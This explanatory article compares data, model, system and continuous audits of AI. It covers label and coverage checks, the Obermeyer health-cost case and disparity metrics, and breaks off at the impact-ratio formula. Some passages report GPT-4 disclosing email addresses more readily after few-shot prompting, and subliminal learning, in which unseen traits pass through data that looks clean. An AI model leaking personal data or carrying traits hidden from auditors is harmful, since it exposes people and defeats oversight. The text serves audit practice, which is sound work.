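# Data, model, system and continuous audits of AI compared

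## What is an AI audit, and how do the four types differ?

An AI audit is an independent check of an artificial intelligence system, or of something the system depends on, against stated expectations. Employers use AI to sort job applications, banks use it to grade borrowers, and public agencies use it to choose which files to investigate. An audit lets people outside the development team find out whether such a system does what its owners claim and whom its mistakes affect. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) traces this young field of study to *Auditing Algorithms*, a 2014 article by Christian Sandvig and colleagues.

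Audits differ in what they examine. A data audit looks at the records a model learned from. A model audit tests the model's outputs, and a system audit also covers the software, people and rules around the model. A continuous audit repeats one or more of these checks while the system is in use.

### What makes a check an audit

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an assessment in which people independent of the builders compare a named target with stated expectations, so that someone is held accountable for the result.

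Auditors can count as independent even if they work for the company that built the system, provided they are adequately separate from the engineers or follow a process distinct from the engineering work. The target has to be a specific thing, ideally a product in use. If a company keeps its product closed, auditors can instead test a widely used public dataset or model. Auditors of the exam-surveillance software Proctorio, for example, tested OpenCV, the open-source software underneath it. A model that researchers trained themselves to illustrate a point does not qualify. The expectations the target is judged against can be as loose as a list of ethical principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule in US hiring, which compares the rates at which groups get through a selection. Birhane and colleagues left out many academic papers on fairness because nothing in the papers was directed, even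 implicitly, at holding anyone to account.

Ordinary testing usually lacks at least one of the marks of an audit. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, describe the standard routine: developers train a model on historical data and, before release, score it on a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases) or on data they held back. An auditor may run the same test, but an audit differs in who runs it, which product is tested, and what depends on the result. A company's own monitoring falls short for a similar reason. Tracking a tool's error rates on a dashboard is useful, but the team that does it also picks the figures and decides who sees them. The dashboard can serve as evidence in an audit once someone separate from that team checks it.

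Not everyone accepts such a broad use of the word "audit". ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria, objects in its *Taxonomy* that people in AI ethics apply the word to any deep look at an algorithm, while financial auditors have long used it more strictly. In its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, separates outside assessments of models from "broader AI auditing practices". In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho still listed the lack of clear standards for an effective audit among the field's problems.

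The terms "internal" and "external" cause even more confusion because writers define them differently. Birhane and colleagues call auditors internal if they have a contract with the organisation under audit (the auditee) and external if they don't. By that definition, the "independent auditors" that large online platforms must hire under the European Union's Digital Services Act are internal. Mökander and colleagues use "internal audit" to mean the work of an in-house function that reports directly to the company's board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, follow the same professional usage and see reporting to the board as supporting the function's independence. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) uses a third set of terms, with first-party audits done by the developer itself, second-party audits by firms under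 contract to it, and third-party audits by organisations with no such tie.

HireVue, which sells tools for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and set the scope itself. The audit is internal by the contract test and second-party in the three-party vocabulary, but anyone who counts a paid outside firm as an independent third party would call it external. The contract test is the most informative of the three here, because the party that pays often decides what the auditor may look at.

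### How a screening model sorts people

An invented example helps to distinguish the four types. A large employer wants software to sort CVs, and it has 50,000 old applications on file. These are the training data, the examples from which the software will learn. Each application has a label, which is the recorded answer that the software learns to predict. Here, the label records whether a recruiter invited the applicant to an interview. The employer wants to know who would do the job well, and past invitations are only a stand-in for that.

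A developer runs a learning program over the examples to produce the model, a mathematical function that takes in a CV and returns a score, here from 0 to 100. The employer sets a threshold of 70. Applicants who score 70 or higher go on to a recruiter, and the rest get a rejection.

Now suppose that 1,000 people apply and that 200 of them would in fact do the job well. That share, 20 per cent, is the base rate. The tool passes 250 applicants. Sorting everyone by what the tool did and by what was true gives four cells, which statisticians call a confusion matrix:

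| | Would do the job well (200) | Would not (800) |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed to a recruiter (250)** | 150 true positives | 100 false positives |
| **Rejected (750)** | 50 false negatives | 700 true negatives |

The tool gets 850 of 1,000 cases right, or 85 per cent. That sounds good until one notices that a tool which rejected everybody would score 80 per cent, simply because most applicants are unsuitable. The separate cells tell more. The tool turns away 50 of the 200 good applicants, a false negative rate of 25 per cent, and lets through 100 of the 800 others, a false positive rate of 12.5 per cent. A higher threshold would cut the second kind of error and add to the first. Where to set it is a decision about which mistake costs more, and the employer makes that decision, not the model. (A real employer could not fill in the bottom row at all, since nobody finds out how the rejected applicants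 would have worked.)

### One tool, four audits

A **data audit** of this tool examines whether the 50,000 applications are a sound basis for the task. The auditor checks which years and offices they come from, how many older applicants or people with foreign degrees they include, who applied the labels and by what rule, and whether the files contain things they should not, such as photographs or notes about health. The evidence is the dataset, or a fair sample of it, and records of how the employer collected it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) also includes privacy and consent in data audits, and points to standard forms of documentation for them, such as "datasheets" that travel with a dataset. The result is mostly a list of gaps and defects, with counts. It does not establish how the finished model behaves. Mökander and colleagues warn that the link between biased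 data and a model's character can be counterintuitive, since biased examples sometimes help developers teach a model to recognise bias and avoid it.

In a **model audit**, the auditor runs CVs through the finished model, rather than examining the old files, to measure how much its selection rates or errors differ between groups. Comparing selection rates requires test applications, the model's scores and each applicant's group. Comparing errors also requires the true answers, so that the auditor can fill in a confusion matrix for each group. Suppose the 1,000 applicants were 500 men and 500 women, and the tool passed 150 men and 100 women. The selection rates are 30 per cent for men and 20 per cent for women. The auditor compares the ratio of these rates, two thirds, with the limit of four fifths and finds that it falls below.

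Numbers of this kind can look fine even when the process that produced them is not. *The argument for holistic AI audits*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, describes an employer whose algorithm favours some groups and who adjusts the results until they look balanced. An audit of outcomes would find nothing wrong, but changing scores on the basis of a protected characteristic is illegal under the US Civil Rights Act of 1991. To notice the change, an auditor would have to look at how the employer produced the outcomes.

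A **system audit** examines whether the whole arrangement is fit for sorting applicants at this employer. It covers the software that turns a PDF into text, the model, the screen the recruiter sees, the rule about the threshold, and any way for applicants to complain. The auditor reads documents and logs, interviews recruiters, watches them work and sends trial applications through the whole process. The faults are often mundane. For example, the text software might garble any CV laid out in two columns, so that the model scores nonsense, and recruiters with 200 files a day to get through might never open anything below 70. A test that feeds clean text to the model would miss both problems.

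System audits end in a reasoned judgement (fit, unfit, or fit on certain conditions), but its form varies. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents on audits that reach beyond the model. They found quantitative metrics in 53.4 per cent, descriptive statements in 41.4 per cent and pass-or-fail outcomes in 34.5 per cent, with about three kinds of output per audit. They also found that an audit described as covering a system may examine only the model. One study set out to audit AI systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, but measured only properties of the models, such as sensitivity, the share of true cases a model catches. Measures for responsible AI in general also focus on models. Davis and colleagues cite a 2025 count by Rismani and colleagues in which about 57 per cent of these measures target the model and 3 per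 cent the full system.

A **continuous audit** checks whether the findings of an earlier audit still hold. They may not if the employer starts to recruit for new kinds of job, or if applicants learn to tailor their CVs to the tool. Each quarter, an auditor could compare incoming CVs with the training data, recompute the selection rates, or count how often recruiters overrule the tool. The auditor uses logs collected over time and, where available, later outcomes such as the performance ratings of people hired. The result is a series of measurements, with a warning when one crosses a set limit.

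| Type | Question | Object | Evidence | Form of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data audit | Are these records a sound basis for the task? | Training or test data and their labels | The dataset, with records of its collection | Description of gaps and defects, with counts |
| Model audit | Do outputs or errors differ between groups? | One model's outputs | Test cases, scores, group membership; true answers for error rates | A number set against a limit |
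| System audit | Is the whole fit for its use here? | Model, software, users, rules and setting | Documents, logs, interviews, observation, trial runs | A reasoned judgement, often with conditions |
| Continuous audit | Does the earlier answer still hold? | Data, model or system, at repeated points in time | Logs and outcomes over time | A series of readings, with warnings |

Even when the evidence is a plain percentage, someone has to decide how serious it is. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), from the audit firm Eticas, works through one such decision in full. It uses public benchmark results for an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to grade how often the model revealed email addresses that someone had placed in the conversation. The rate was 0 per cent when the request came without examples, 51 per cent after one example of a model giving an address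 away, and 84 per cent after three. On the firm's scale these rates have severities of 1, 4 and 5, and the worst severity sets the grade, which here is E, the lowest. Averaging the rates to 45 per cent would have hidden how quickly the model stopped refusing. The top severity begins at 60 per cent for addresses in the conversation, but at 30 per cent for personal details that a model memorised in training, because, the firm reasons, the user then has no idea of the exposure. These thresholds are judgements, and another firm could set them differently and give the same figures a different grade.

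### "Continuous" names a timing

Data, model and system audits are named for what the auditor examines. "Continuous" describes only when and how often the auditor does so, so a continuous audit always examines data, a model or a system. Mökander and colleagues treat timing separately from the object of the audit. They divide audits into those before and those after deployment, and the later ones into snapshots and continuous audits. Slightly awkwardly, they count a check that recurs on fixed dates as a snapshot, and only ongoing monitoring of performance as continuous. In a looser, common usage, a regular series of checks is continuous too. *AuditMAI* (2024), which borrows the idea of continuous auditing from financial auditing, refers to automatic periodic controls and risk assessments.

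Gomez and colleagues, writing about the companies that build the most advanced models, likewise treat frequency (annual, quarterly, ad hoc or continuous) and scope as separate choices. But the choices affect each other. They judge that findings about a model go out of date fastest, because the model and the tricks for getting around its safeguards keep changing. Findings about logging and access controls last longer, and findings about who holds authority in the company last longest. An auditor who can repeat only one check therefore has some reason to choose the one on the model.

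### Rival ways to divide the field

The division of AI audits into data, model, system and continuous audits is convenient but not standard. The first three types are defined by what is audited and the fourth by when, and most authors keep these two distinctions separate. Several also divide the objects of an audit differently, and some do not divide them at all. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (2025), for example, includes inputs, outputs, the decision process and the training data in a single definition of an audit.

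Birhane and colleagues conducted the broadest survey, collecting 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022. They sorted them into audits of products, models or algorithms; data audits; "ecosystem" audits, which also examine the communities and surroundings that a system affects or depends on; and commentary on auditing itself. The percentages they give for the 337 studies with abstracts imply that most, roughly 212, were product, model or algorithm audits, alongside about 46 data audits, 15 ecosystem audits and 64 works of commentary. Products and models share a group because researchers test them with similar methods, so the group includes both a study of YouTube's comment moderation and a study of the language model GPT-3. Birhane and colleagues also call data audits "also a kind of model audit". Ecosystem audits are the closest to system audits, but they are broader in scope. They also use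 qualitative methods more often than product and model audits do. Interviews, workshops or other qualitative methods appear in 6 of the 15 ecosystem abstracts, compared with 13 of the roughly 212 in the largest group.

Mökander and colleagues designed a three-layer scheme for large language models, the text-generating models behind chatbots, which one company trains and many others build on. A governance audit examines the procedures of the company that trains the model. A model audit tests the model after its initial training and before it is adapted to a particular job. An application audit follows a product built on the model, and this is the layer where they want continuous checking. If the invented CV tool ran on such a language model, the employer would deal directly only with the application audit. A "model audit" in this scheme is much broader than a comparison between groups. It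 covers performance, robustness, truthfulness and the leaking of training data, and it includes the review of training data that elsewhere counts as a data audit. In *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024) extend the layers to models that produce images, audio or code, and concede that the boundaries overlap and could be drawn in several ways.

Gomez and colleagues use "system-level" in another sense, to mean the controls around an advanced model, such as access rights, monitoring and incident response. Their usage does not include people such as recruiters or caseworkers. Vadlamani and colleagues adopt six targets from the US standards agency NIST, ranging from basic functioning to large-scale social impact.

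Audits can also be classified by criteria other than what they examine. Mökander and colleagues separate compliance audits, which compare a system with fixed rules, from risk audits, which are open-ended inquiries into what could go wrong. They also separate adversarial audits, which proceed without the company's help, from collaborative ones. Verma and colleagues classify audits by the standard applied, which may be ethical, legal or technical. Other schemes use how much of the system the auditor can see. These distinctions can apply to any of the four types. A model audit, for example, can be adversarial or collaborative, and can measure the model against a statute or a benchmark. Audits of a company's management system, for instance against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, fall outside the four types because they examine procedures rather than the AI.

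## What can an audit of the training data find?

A data audit can begin before anyone has trained a model. Galdon Clavell's *Checklist for AI Auditing*, a 2023 guide for Europe's data protection authorities, lists eight steps at which bias can enter between the world and an automated decision. The first four concern the data alone: someone turns part of the world into data, treats the data as covering a population, draws a sample, and reduces the sample to variables and values. Auditors check these steps mostly by counting, reading samples and searching an index. Sometimes they also remove or change part of the data and retrain the model to see what difference it makes.

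### Origin and permission

An auditor checks where data came from by tracing each dataset back through its copies to the original source, then compares the terms there with the planned use. For personal data, the auditor also asks what legal ground covers each stage of use (in the European Union, data protection law requires one). Tracing is slow because developers often repackage one another's datasets.

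In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, a group of legal and machine-learning researchers (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced 1,858 text datasets that developers use for fine-tuning, which means adjusting a trained model with further examples. Annotators collected the licences listed on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three sites where developers share code and data, then looked for a licence that the creators had attached to the data itself. Where they found several, they applied the strictest terms. The sites listed no licence for 69 to 72 per cent of the datasets, and the annotators' search cut that share to about 30 per cent. GitHub's listing was looser than the creators' own terms in 29 per cent of cases and Hugging Face's in 27 per cent, often because an uploader had mistaken the licence on the code for a licence on the data.

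A dataset with a correct licence may still contain material with stricter terms. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, extended the audit to 3,916 datasets and also read the sources' terms. By volume, 21 per cent of the text carried a non-commercial licence, but 99.8 per cent had at least one source that restricts commercial use. The second figure was 78 per cent for speech and 99 per cent for video. Much of the text came from commercial language models whose makers forbid customers to use the output to build competing models. Lawyers dispute whether such terms bind someone who only downloaded the dataset, so these percentages measure legal risk rather than violations.

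Parts of this check are easy to automate. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,015 datasets labelled with permissive licences such as MIT, which allow almost any reuse as long as the licence text and copyright notice are kept with the material. A program compared the files with a library of known licence texts. It found no full licence text in 96.5 per cent of the datasets, and only 2.3 per cent had both the text and the notice. Among the software applications at the end of the same supply chains, 74.2 per cent had both.

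### Coverage

A dataset can be lawful and still not represent the people the model will serve. To check coverage, auditors compare each group's share of the records with its share of that population. Choosing the right population is harder than counting the records. For example, if the employer with the CV tool is about to open warehouses, its old applications for office jobs may have exactly the same mix of groups as last year's applicants but still be a poor basis for assessing warehouse applicants.

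Galdon Clavell asks auditors to check how features intersect as well as how each is distributed. Auditors can miss a small subgroup if they look only at the total for each feature. Suppose the files hold 20,000 women and 4,000 people over 55, but only 90 women over 55. If recruiters invited a tenth of those 90, the model has only nine examples of success to learn from in that group.

For language data, Mahari and colleagues turned coverage into a score. For each country, they took the share of people who speak a given language, multiplied it by the number of datasets that contain the language, and added up the products over all languages:

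$$S_k = \sum_{l} p_{kl}\, n_l$$

Here $p_{kl}$ is the share of people in country $k$ who speak language $l$, and $n_l$ is the number of datasets that include that language. English-speaking and western European countries scored highest, while much of Asia, Africa and South America scored low. The score overstates how well poorer countries are represented, because text in their languages almost always came from North American or European creators and websites.

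An auditor's findings can depend on the measure used. An auditor who counted only languages would have reported progress in the datasets that Longpre and colleagues examined, because the number of languages had grown every year and passed 600 by 2024. But the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for an even spread to 1 for complete concentration, had stayed above 0.7 with no significant improvement since 2013. Organisations in Africa and South America had created less than 0.2 per cent of the content.

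### Errors in the labels

The auditor first checks the labels for clerical errors. The auditor draws a random sample, has qualified people relabel it without seeing the recorded answers, and counts the disagreements in each group. For the CV tool, two recruiters might reread 300 past applications. If they would have invited many of the older applicants whom their predecessors rejected, the labels probably reflect the predecessors' habits.

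Rereading cannot show whether the label records the right thing. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, which concerns hospital readmissions, therefore includes a question about whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Even a medical diagnosis is partly a proxy. According to *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, clinicians' judgement and the resources available to them can affect which diagnosis a patient's record contains, so two populations with the same burden of disease can end up with different labels.

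### Labels that exist only for some cases

A different fault arises when someone decides which cases get a true answer. Suppose a safety agency covers two districts, North and South, each with 10,000 businesses, 10 per cent of which break the rules. Inspectors visit a random 40 per cent of the businesses in North and a random 20 per cent in South, and they catch every violation at the businesses they visit. The agency's database lists every unvisited business as having no violation.

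| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| True violations | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Businesses inspected | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Violations on record | 400 (4%) | 200 (2%) |
| Violations per inspection | 10% | 10% |

A model trained on this database learns that a business in North is twice as risky as one in South. A model audit that uses the same database for its true answers will miss the error, because the model's predictions of 4 per cent for North and 2 per cent for South match the records. Holding back some records for testing doesn't help, because they have the same fault, and neither does adding more data of the same kind.

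The data auditor can find the error by asking how each business got its label. If there is a log of inspections, the auditor can divide violations by visits instead of by businesses, and the difference between the districts disappears. Without the log, the auditor can't tell from the database whether a business passed inspection or was never inspected.

Dividing by visits works here only because the inspectors chose businesses at random. Suppose inspectors in South follow tip-offs instead and find violations on 15 per cent of their 2,000 visits, or 300 violations. South now looks worse than North per visit, although the true rates are still equal. The other 700 violations are among the 8,000 unvisited businesses, a rate of 8.75 per cent. To estimate the true rate, the agency has to inspect some businesses at random, which costs money and sends inspectors to places they have no reason to suspect.

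The error can also perpetuate itself. If the agency allocates next year's 6,000 inspections in proportion to the model's predicted risk, North again gets 4,000 and South gets 2,000. Inspectors again find 400 violations in North and 200 in South, and the new records seem to confirm the model's predictions.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it is common. A bank, like the employer with the CV tool, sees outcomes only for the people it accepted. Police records of crime partly reflect where officers look. The labels for Amsterdam's welfare fraud model came from past investigations.

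### How health costs stood in for illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known label fault in AI auditing, which involved no clerical error or missing outcomes. The paper examined a commercial tool that US health systems used to pick patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this class to about 200 million people a year.

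The team worked with a large academic hospital and obtained the tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, along with their insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results. The hospital automatically marked patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. The tool used one year of a patient's claims, excluding race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the next. The label was therefore total cost, but the programme was meant to help the people with the greatest health needs.

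The researchers first compared Black and White patients with the same score and found that the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients than among White patients with the same score.

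Then the team compared the scores with costs, the outcome the tool had learned to predict, and found almost no bias. At the median score, Black patients' later costs were \$5,147 and White patients' were \$4,995. In the top 5 per cent, the figures were \$35,541 and \$34,059. Statisticians call such a model well calibrated, because a given score corresponds to about the same outcome for either group. Someone who audited the tool only against its own label could reasonably have passed it. Cost was also the industry's usual measure. The Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used tools, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

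Both results can hold because equally ill patients did not cost the same. Black patients generated \$1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons from earlier research, including poverty, difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. When less money is spent on one group than on another that is equally ill, an accurate forecast of spending understates the first group's illness.

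The team estimated the effect on selection by simulating a correction. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically marked rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. They then compared the patients whom each model placed in the top 3 per cent of risk:

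| Label | Share of all costs in top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in top group | Black patients in top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicts its own label best, but the differences in performance are modest. The share of Black patients in the top group, however, nearly doubles from the first row to the last. A developer who chose between these models by overall accuracy would hardly notice how the choice of label affected Black patients.

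After finishing the analysis, the team contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. This helped test whether the result was peculiar to one hospital's records. Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

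The audit compared the model's scores with a second outcome that was closer to the programme's purpose, so it was a model audit that uncovered a fault in the data. It required records that outside auditors seldom get: the scores, the patients' race, and health outcomes that did not come from billing. Later work suggests that labels can be compared using fewer patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that identified the less biased label in this same case from a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of the available data. But the auditor still needs a better outcome that someone has already recorded.

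### Missing values by group

Counting missing values is one of the simplest checks. The auditor calculates the share of empty fields for each variable in each group, then finds out how the developer handled them. Suppose the CV files come from 40,000 younger and 10,000 older applicants, and employment dates are incomplete in 5 per cent of files from younger applicants and 30 per cent of files from older applicants, who have longer careers. A developer who deletes incomplete files keeps 38,000 younger and 7,000 older applicants. The older group's share falls from 20 to under 16 per cent, and the older applicants who remain are those with the tidiest careers.

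The other common remedy is imputation, which means filling a blank with an estimate, such as the average for similar people. If most of those people belong to a different group from the person whose value is missing, the estimate may be systematically wrong. Galdon Clavell asks for documentation of the procedures and algorithms behind any imputation, because afterwards a filled-in value looks the same as a recorded one.

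*Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes that health records may contain missing or wrong information about a patient's race and ethnicity, which undermines comparisons by race. It also notes that pulse oximeters, the finger clips that measure oxygen in the blood, vary in accuracy with skin characteristics, so a column of readings with no missing values can still be biased by race. To find this bias, an auditor needs to know how staff took the measurements, or needs a second measurement to compare them with.

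### Duplicates and overlap with the test set

Repeated records give some cases more weight than others. Worse, if a record appears in both the training set and the test set, a model can get it right in the test by having memorised the answer. Suppose a model gets 80 per cent of new cases right, but 200 of the 1,000 cases in its test set are copies of training cases, and it gets all of those right. Its test score is then 84 per cent.

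To find exact copies, an auditor computes a hash of every record (a short fingerprint that is the same for identical records) and looks for repeats. Near-copies are harder to find. For text, the auditor searches an index for long runs of shared words. For images, the auditor compares numerical summaries that stay similar when someone crops or resizes a picture. In a table about people, the auditor looks for the same person under two record numbers, such as an applicant who applied twice.

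Developers of large datasets often run these checks themselves. The makers of DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of images and captions from the web, started with 16.8 billion downloaded images. They filtered out sexual and toxic material, then removed images that also appeared in their planned evaluation sets, and ended with 12.8 billion. An outside auditor can repeat the check for overlap only if they have both the training set and the evaluation sets.

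### Unlawful or harmful content

Auditors cannot look at billions of images, so they search for particular kinds of content. Sometimes searching the labels is enough. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built 80 Million Tiny Images in 2006 by copying 53,464 nouns from WordNet, a dictionary database, and running them through image search engines. In 2020 Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane searched the list of nouns and found racist and misogynist slurs used as labels for pictures of people. The creators withdrew the dataset that year instead of repairing it. They explained that the dataset was too large and its images, at 32 by 32 pixels, too small for people to reliably recognise and remove the offensive ones by hand.

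Auditors need a way to find images of child sexual abuse without looking at them, and possessing such images is a crime in most countries. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported on LAION-5B, a set of about five billion links to captioned images, part of which was used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Thiel used the dataset's safety scores to narrow the search, then checked candidates against hashes of images that child protection organisations had already identified. He found more than 3,200 suspected images, of which outside organisations confirmed about 1,000. As Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, the dataset went offline that month, and in August 2024 its developers released a version, Re-LAION-5B, without the links to the detected material. The developers had removed 2,236 links. Hash matching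 finds mainly images that somebody has already reported, so the count is a minimum. Releasing the new version also did not change models already trained on the old one.

Hong and colleagues audited CommonPool, the successor to LAION-5B, for personal information. In April 2025 they downloaded a random 0.1 per cent of it, or 12.8 million samples, and ran software that extracts the text inside images. Another program flagged personal details such as names, addresses and card numbers in that text and in the captions. It raised many false alarms, such as mistaking random strings of digits for account numbers, so the researchers counted only what they had confirmed by eye. They found credit cards, driving licences, passports and children's birth certificates.

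The researchers estimated how many CVs the dataset contains by checking a sample of one thousandth of it. A keyword search of the sample returned 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Removing templates and illegible images left 805. The researchers then searched online for each person and kept the 168 CVs that matched a public profile or news item on at least three details, such as a job title and a university. From these, they estimate that the whole dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such CVs. The true number of CVs is probably higher, because the search missed some documents and some real people have no public profile.

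Hong and colleagues also tested the software that blurs faces in CommonPool by default, and estimate that it misses at least 100 million faces. In an earlier retraining experiment, the dataset's makers had trained models on blurred and unblurred versions of the images and found similar performance. But the models trained on blurred images could still classify people by race and gender much better than chance. The makers suspected that the models were using clues outside the face or that the blurring was incomplete, and the later audit makes the second explanation more plausible.

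Datasets like these also change over time. CommonPool is a table of links, and 21.4 per cent of the sampled links had stopped working by April 2025. People who download it in different years therefore train on different images, and an audit describes only the copy the auditor examined.

### Training data that auditors cannot see

All these checks require access to the data, and the companies behind most commercial models don't disclose what they trained on. Many data audits therefore examine open datasets instead, as Birhane and colleagues observe. CommonPool is one such dataset. Hong and colleagues could not establish whether any popular commercial model was trained on it, but they argue that any large dataset scraped from the web may contain personal data. That is a reasonable inference about web scraping in general, but it doesn't establish what a particular company's training data contains.

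Public models are not much more open. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a study of licences, found that only 7.1 per cent of models on Hugging Face declare their training data. The study could not determine whether developers who disclose are more or less careful than the rest, so findings from the disclosed models may not hold for the others.

### Clean data, unwanted behaviour

Even an auditor with complete access to the training data can miss a trait that a model picks up from it, because the trait may be one that no reader would find there. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in 2025. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained something other than numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the same base model, the student, on the rest. An auditor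 reading that training set would have seen only numbers, but the student often named the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argued that the effect depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged. In their tests the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended on context. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when its standing instructions matched those in training, and in 12.9 per cent when the researchers removed them. An untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent.

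In November 2026, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, by Feng, Springer and colleagues, disputed the claim that LoRA is the cause. The researchers adjusted the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the model, separately for each size of add-on. The peak in the middle then disappeared, and the smallest add-ons passed on the trait best. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite 87 per cent of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3 per cent of the time. But fully fine-tuned students also picked up the preference when given far more data. Ordinary techniques that keep a model close to its starting point strengthened the effect too.

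This last result is the most awkward for auditors, because the same file can be harmless in one training run and harmful in another, and inspecting the data alone could not show which. But the experiments mostly concern whimsical preferences, and some hidden signals are easier to detect than they first seemed. In a related experiment, the teacher answered ordinary questions, and filters removed every answer that hinted at its preference. Feng and colleagues report that people and AI judges could still often identify the preference by reading the remaining answers.

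Checking the data's origin matters more as developers train on more text written by other models. In the fine-tuning datasets that Longpre and colleagues traced, the volume of such text was less than 0.1 per cent of the volume from online encyclopedias in 2020 and 10 per cent of it in 2024. An auditor who cannot see a trait in the data can still ask which model produced the data and which model will be trained on it. Subliminal learning is strongest when the two share a base model.

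## What does an audit of one model's disparities measure?

Auditors cannot determine how a finished model treats people from its training data alone, so they also test its outputs. They usually compare groups on a disparity metric, such as the ratio of two selection rates or the gap between two error rates. Calculating the metric takes minutes, but most of the work is in the choices that come before it, which are also the most open to dispute.

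### From groups to a verdict

The auditor first chooses the groups to compare, and decides whether to include combinations such as women over 55. The auditor then chooses the outcome, which for the CV tool could be a pass to the recruiter, an interview or a job offer. Only the pass depends on the model alone. The auditor also fixes the threshold, then picks a metric and decides what value counts as a failure.

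Auditors take test cases from records of real people or invent them. Records reflect the mix of people the model is used on, but they often lack the correct answer for each case. Invented cases are usually matched applications, identical except for a name or another sign of group membership. If the model treats two matched applications differently, qualifications can't explain the difference. Auditors don't need correct answers to make this comparison, but it tests only the signals they wrote into the applications. It also provides little information about the real applicant pool, where groups may differ in more than their names.

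The auditor runs the cases, counts the results for each group, computes the metric, works out how far chance could have moved it, and compares the result with the limit.

### The usual metrics

Most disparity metrics come from the four cells of the confusion matrix: true positives (TP), false positives (FP), false negatives (FN) and true negatives (TN). The auditor uses these counts to compute each rate separately for each group.

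| Metric | What it measures | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of the whole group that the model selects | $\frac{TP+FP}{TP+FP+FN+TN}$ |
| Recall, or true positive rate (TPR) | Share selected among people who truly have the property | $\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$ |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share selected among people who lack it | $\frac{FP}{FP+TN}$ |
| Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of selected people who truly have it | $\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$ |
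| False discovery rate (FDR) | Share of selected people who lack it | $\frac{FP}{TP+FP} = 1-PPV$ |

The false positive rate and the false discovery rate are easy to confuse because both are based on the same mistakes. The CV tool passed 100 unsuitable applicants. Its false positive rate was 12.5 per cent (100 of the 800 unsuitable applicants), and its false discovery rate was 40 per cent (100 of the 250 applicants it passed).

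Calibration, which the health tool had when judged by costs, requires the same true rate in each group at every score $s$. In symbols, with $Y=1$ for people who have the property, $S$ for the score and $G$ for the group:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=a) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=b)$$

Which metric matters most depends on whether being selected helps or harms a person. An auditor of the CV tool would look closely at recall, because a false negative denies a good applicant a job, and an auditor of a fraud model at the false positive rate, because a false positive sends investigators to an innocent household.

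The impact ratio compares selection rates only. It divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group:

$$IR_g = \frac{SR_g}{\max_h SR_h}$$

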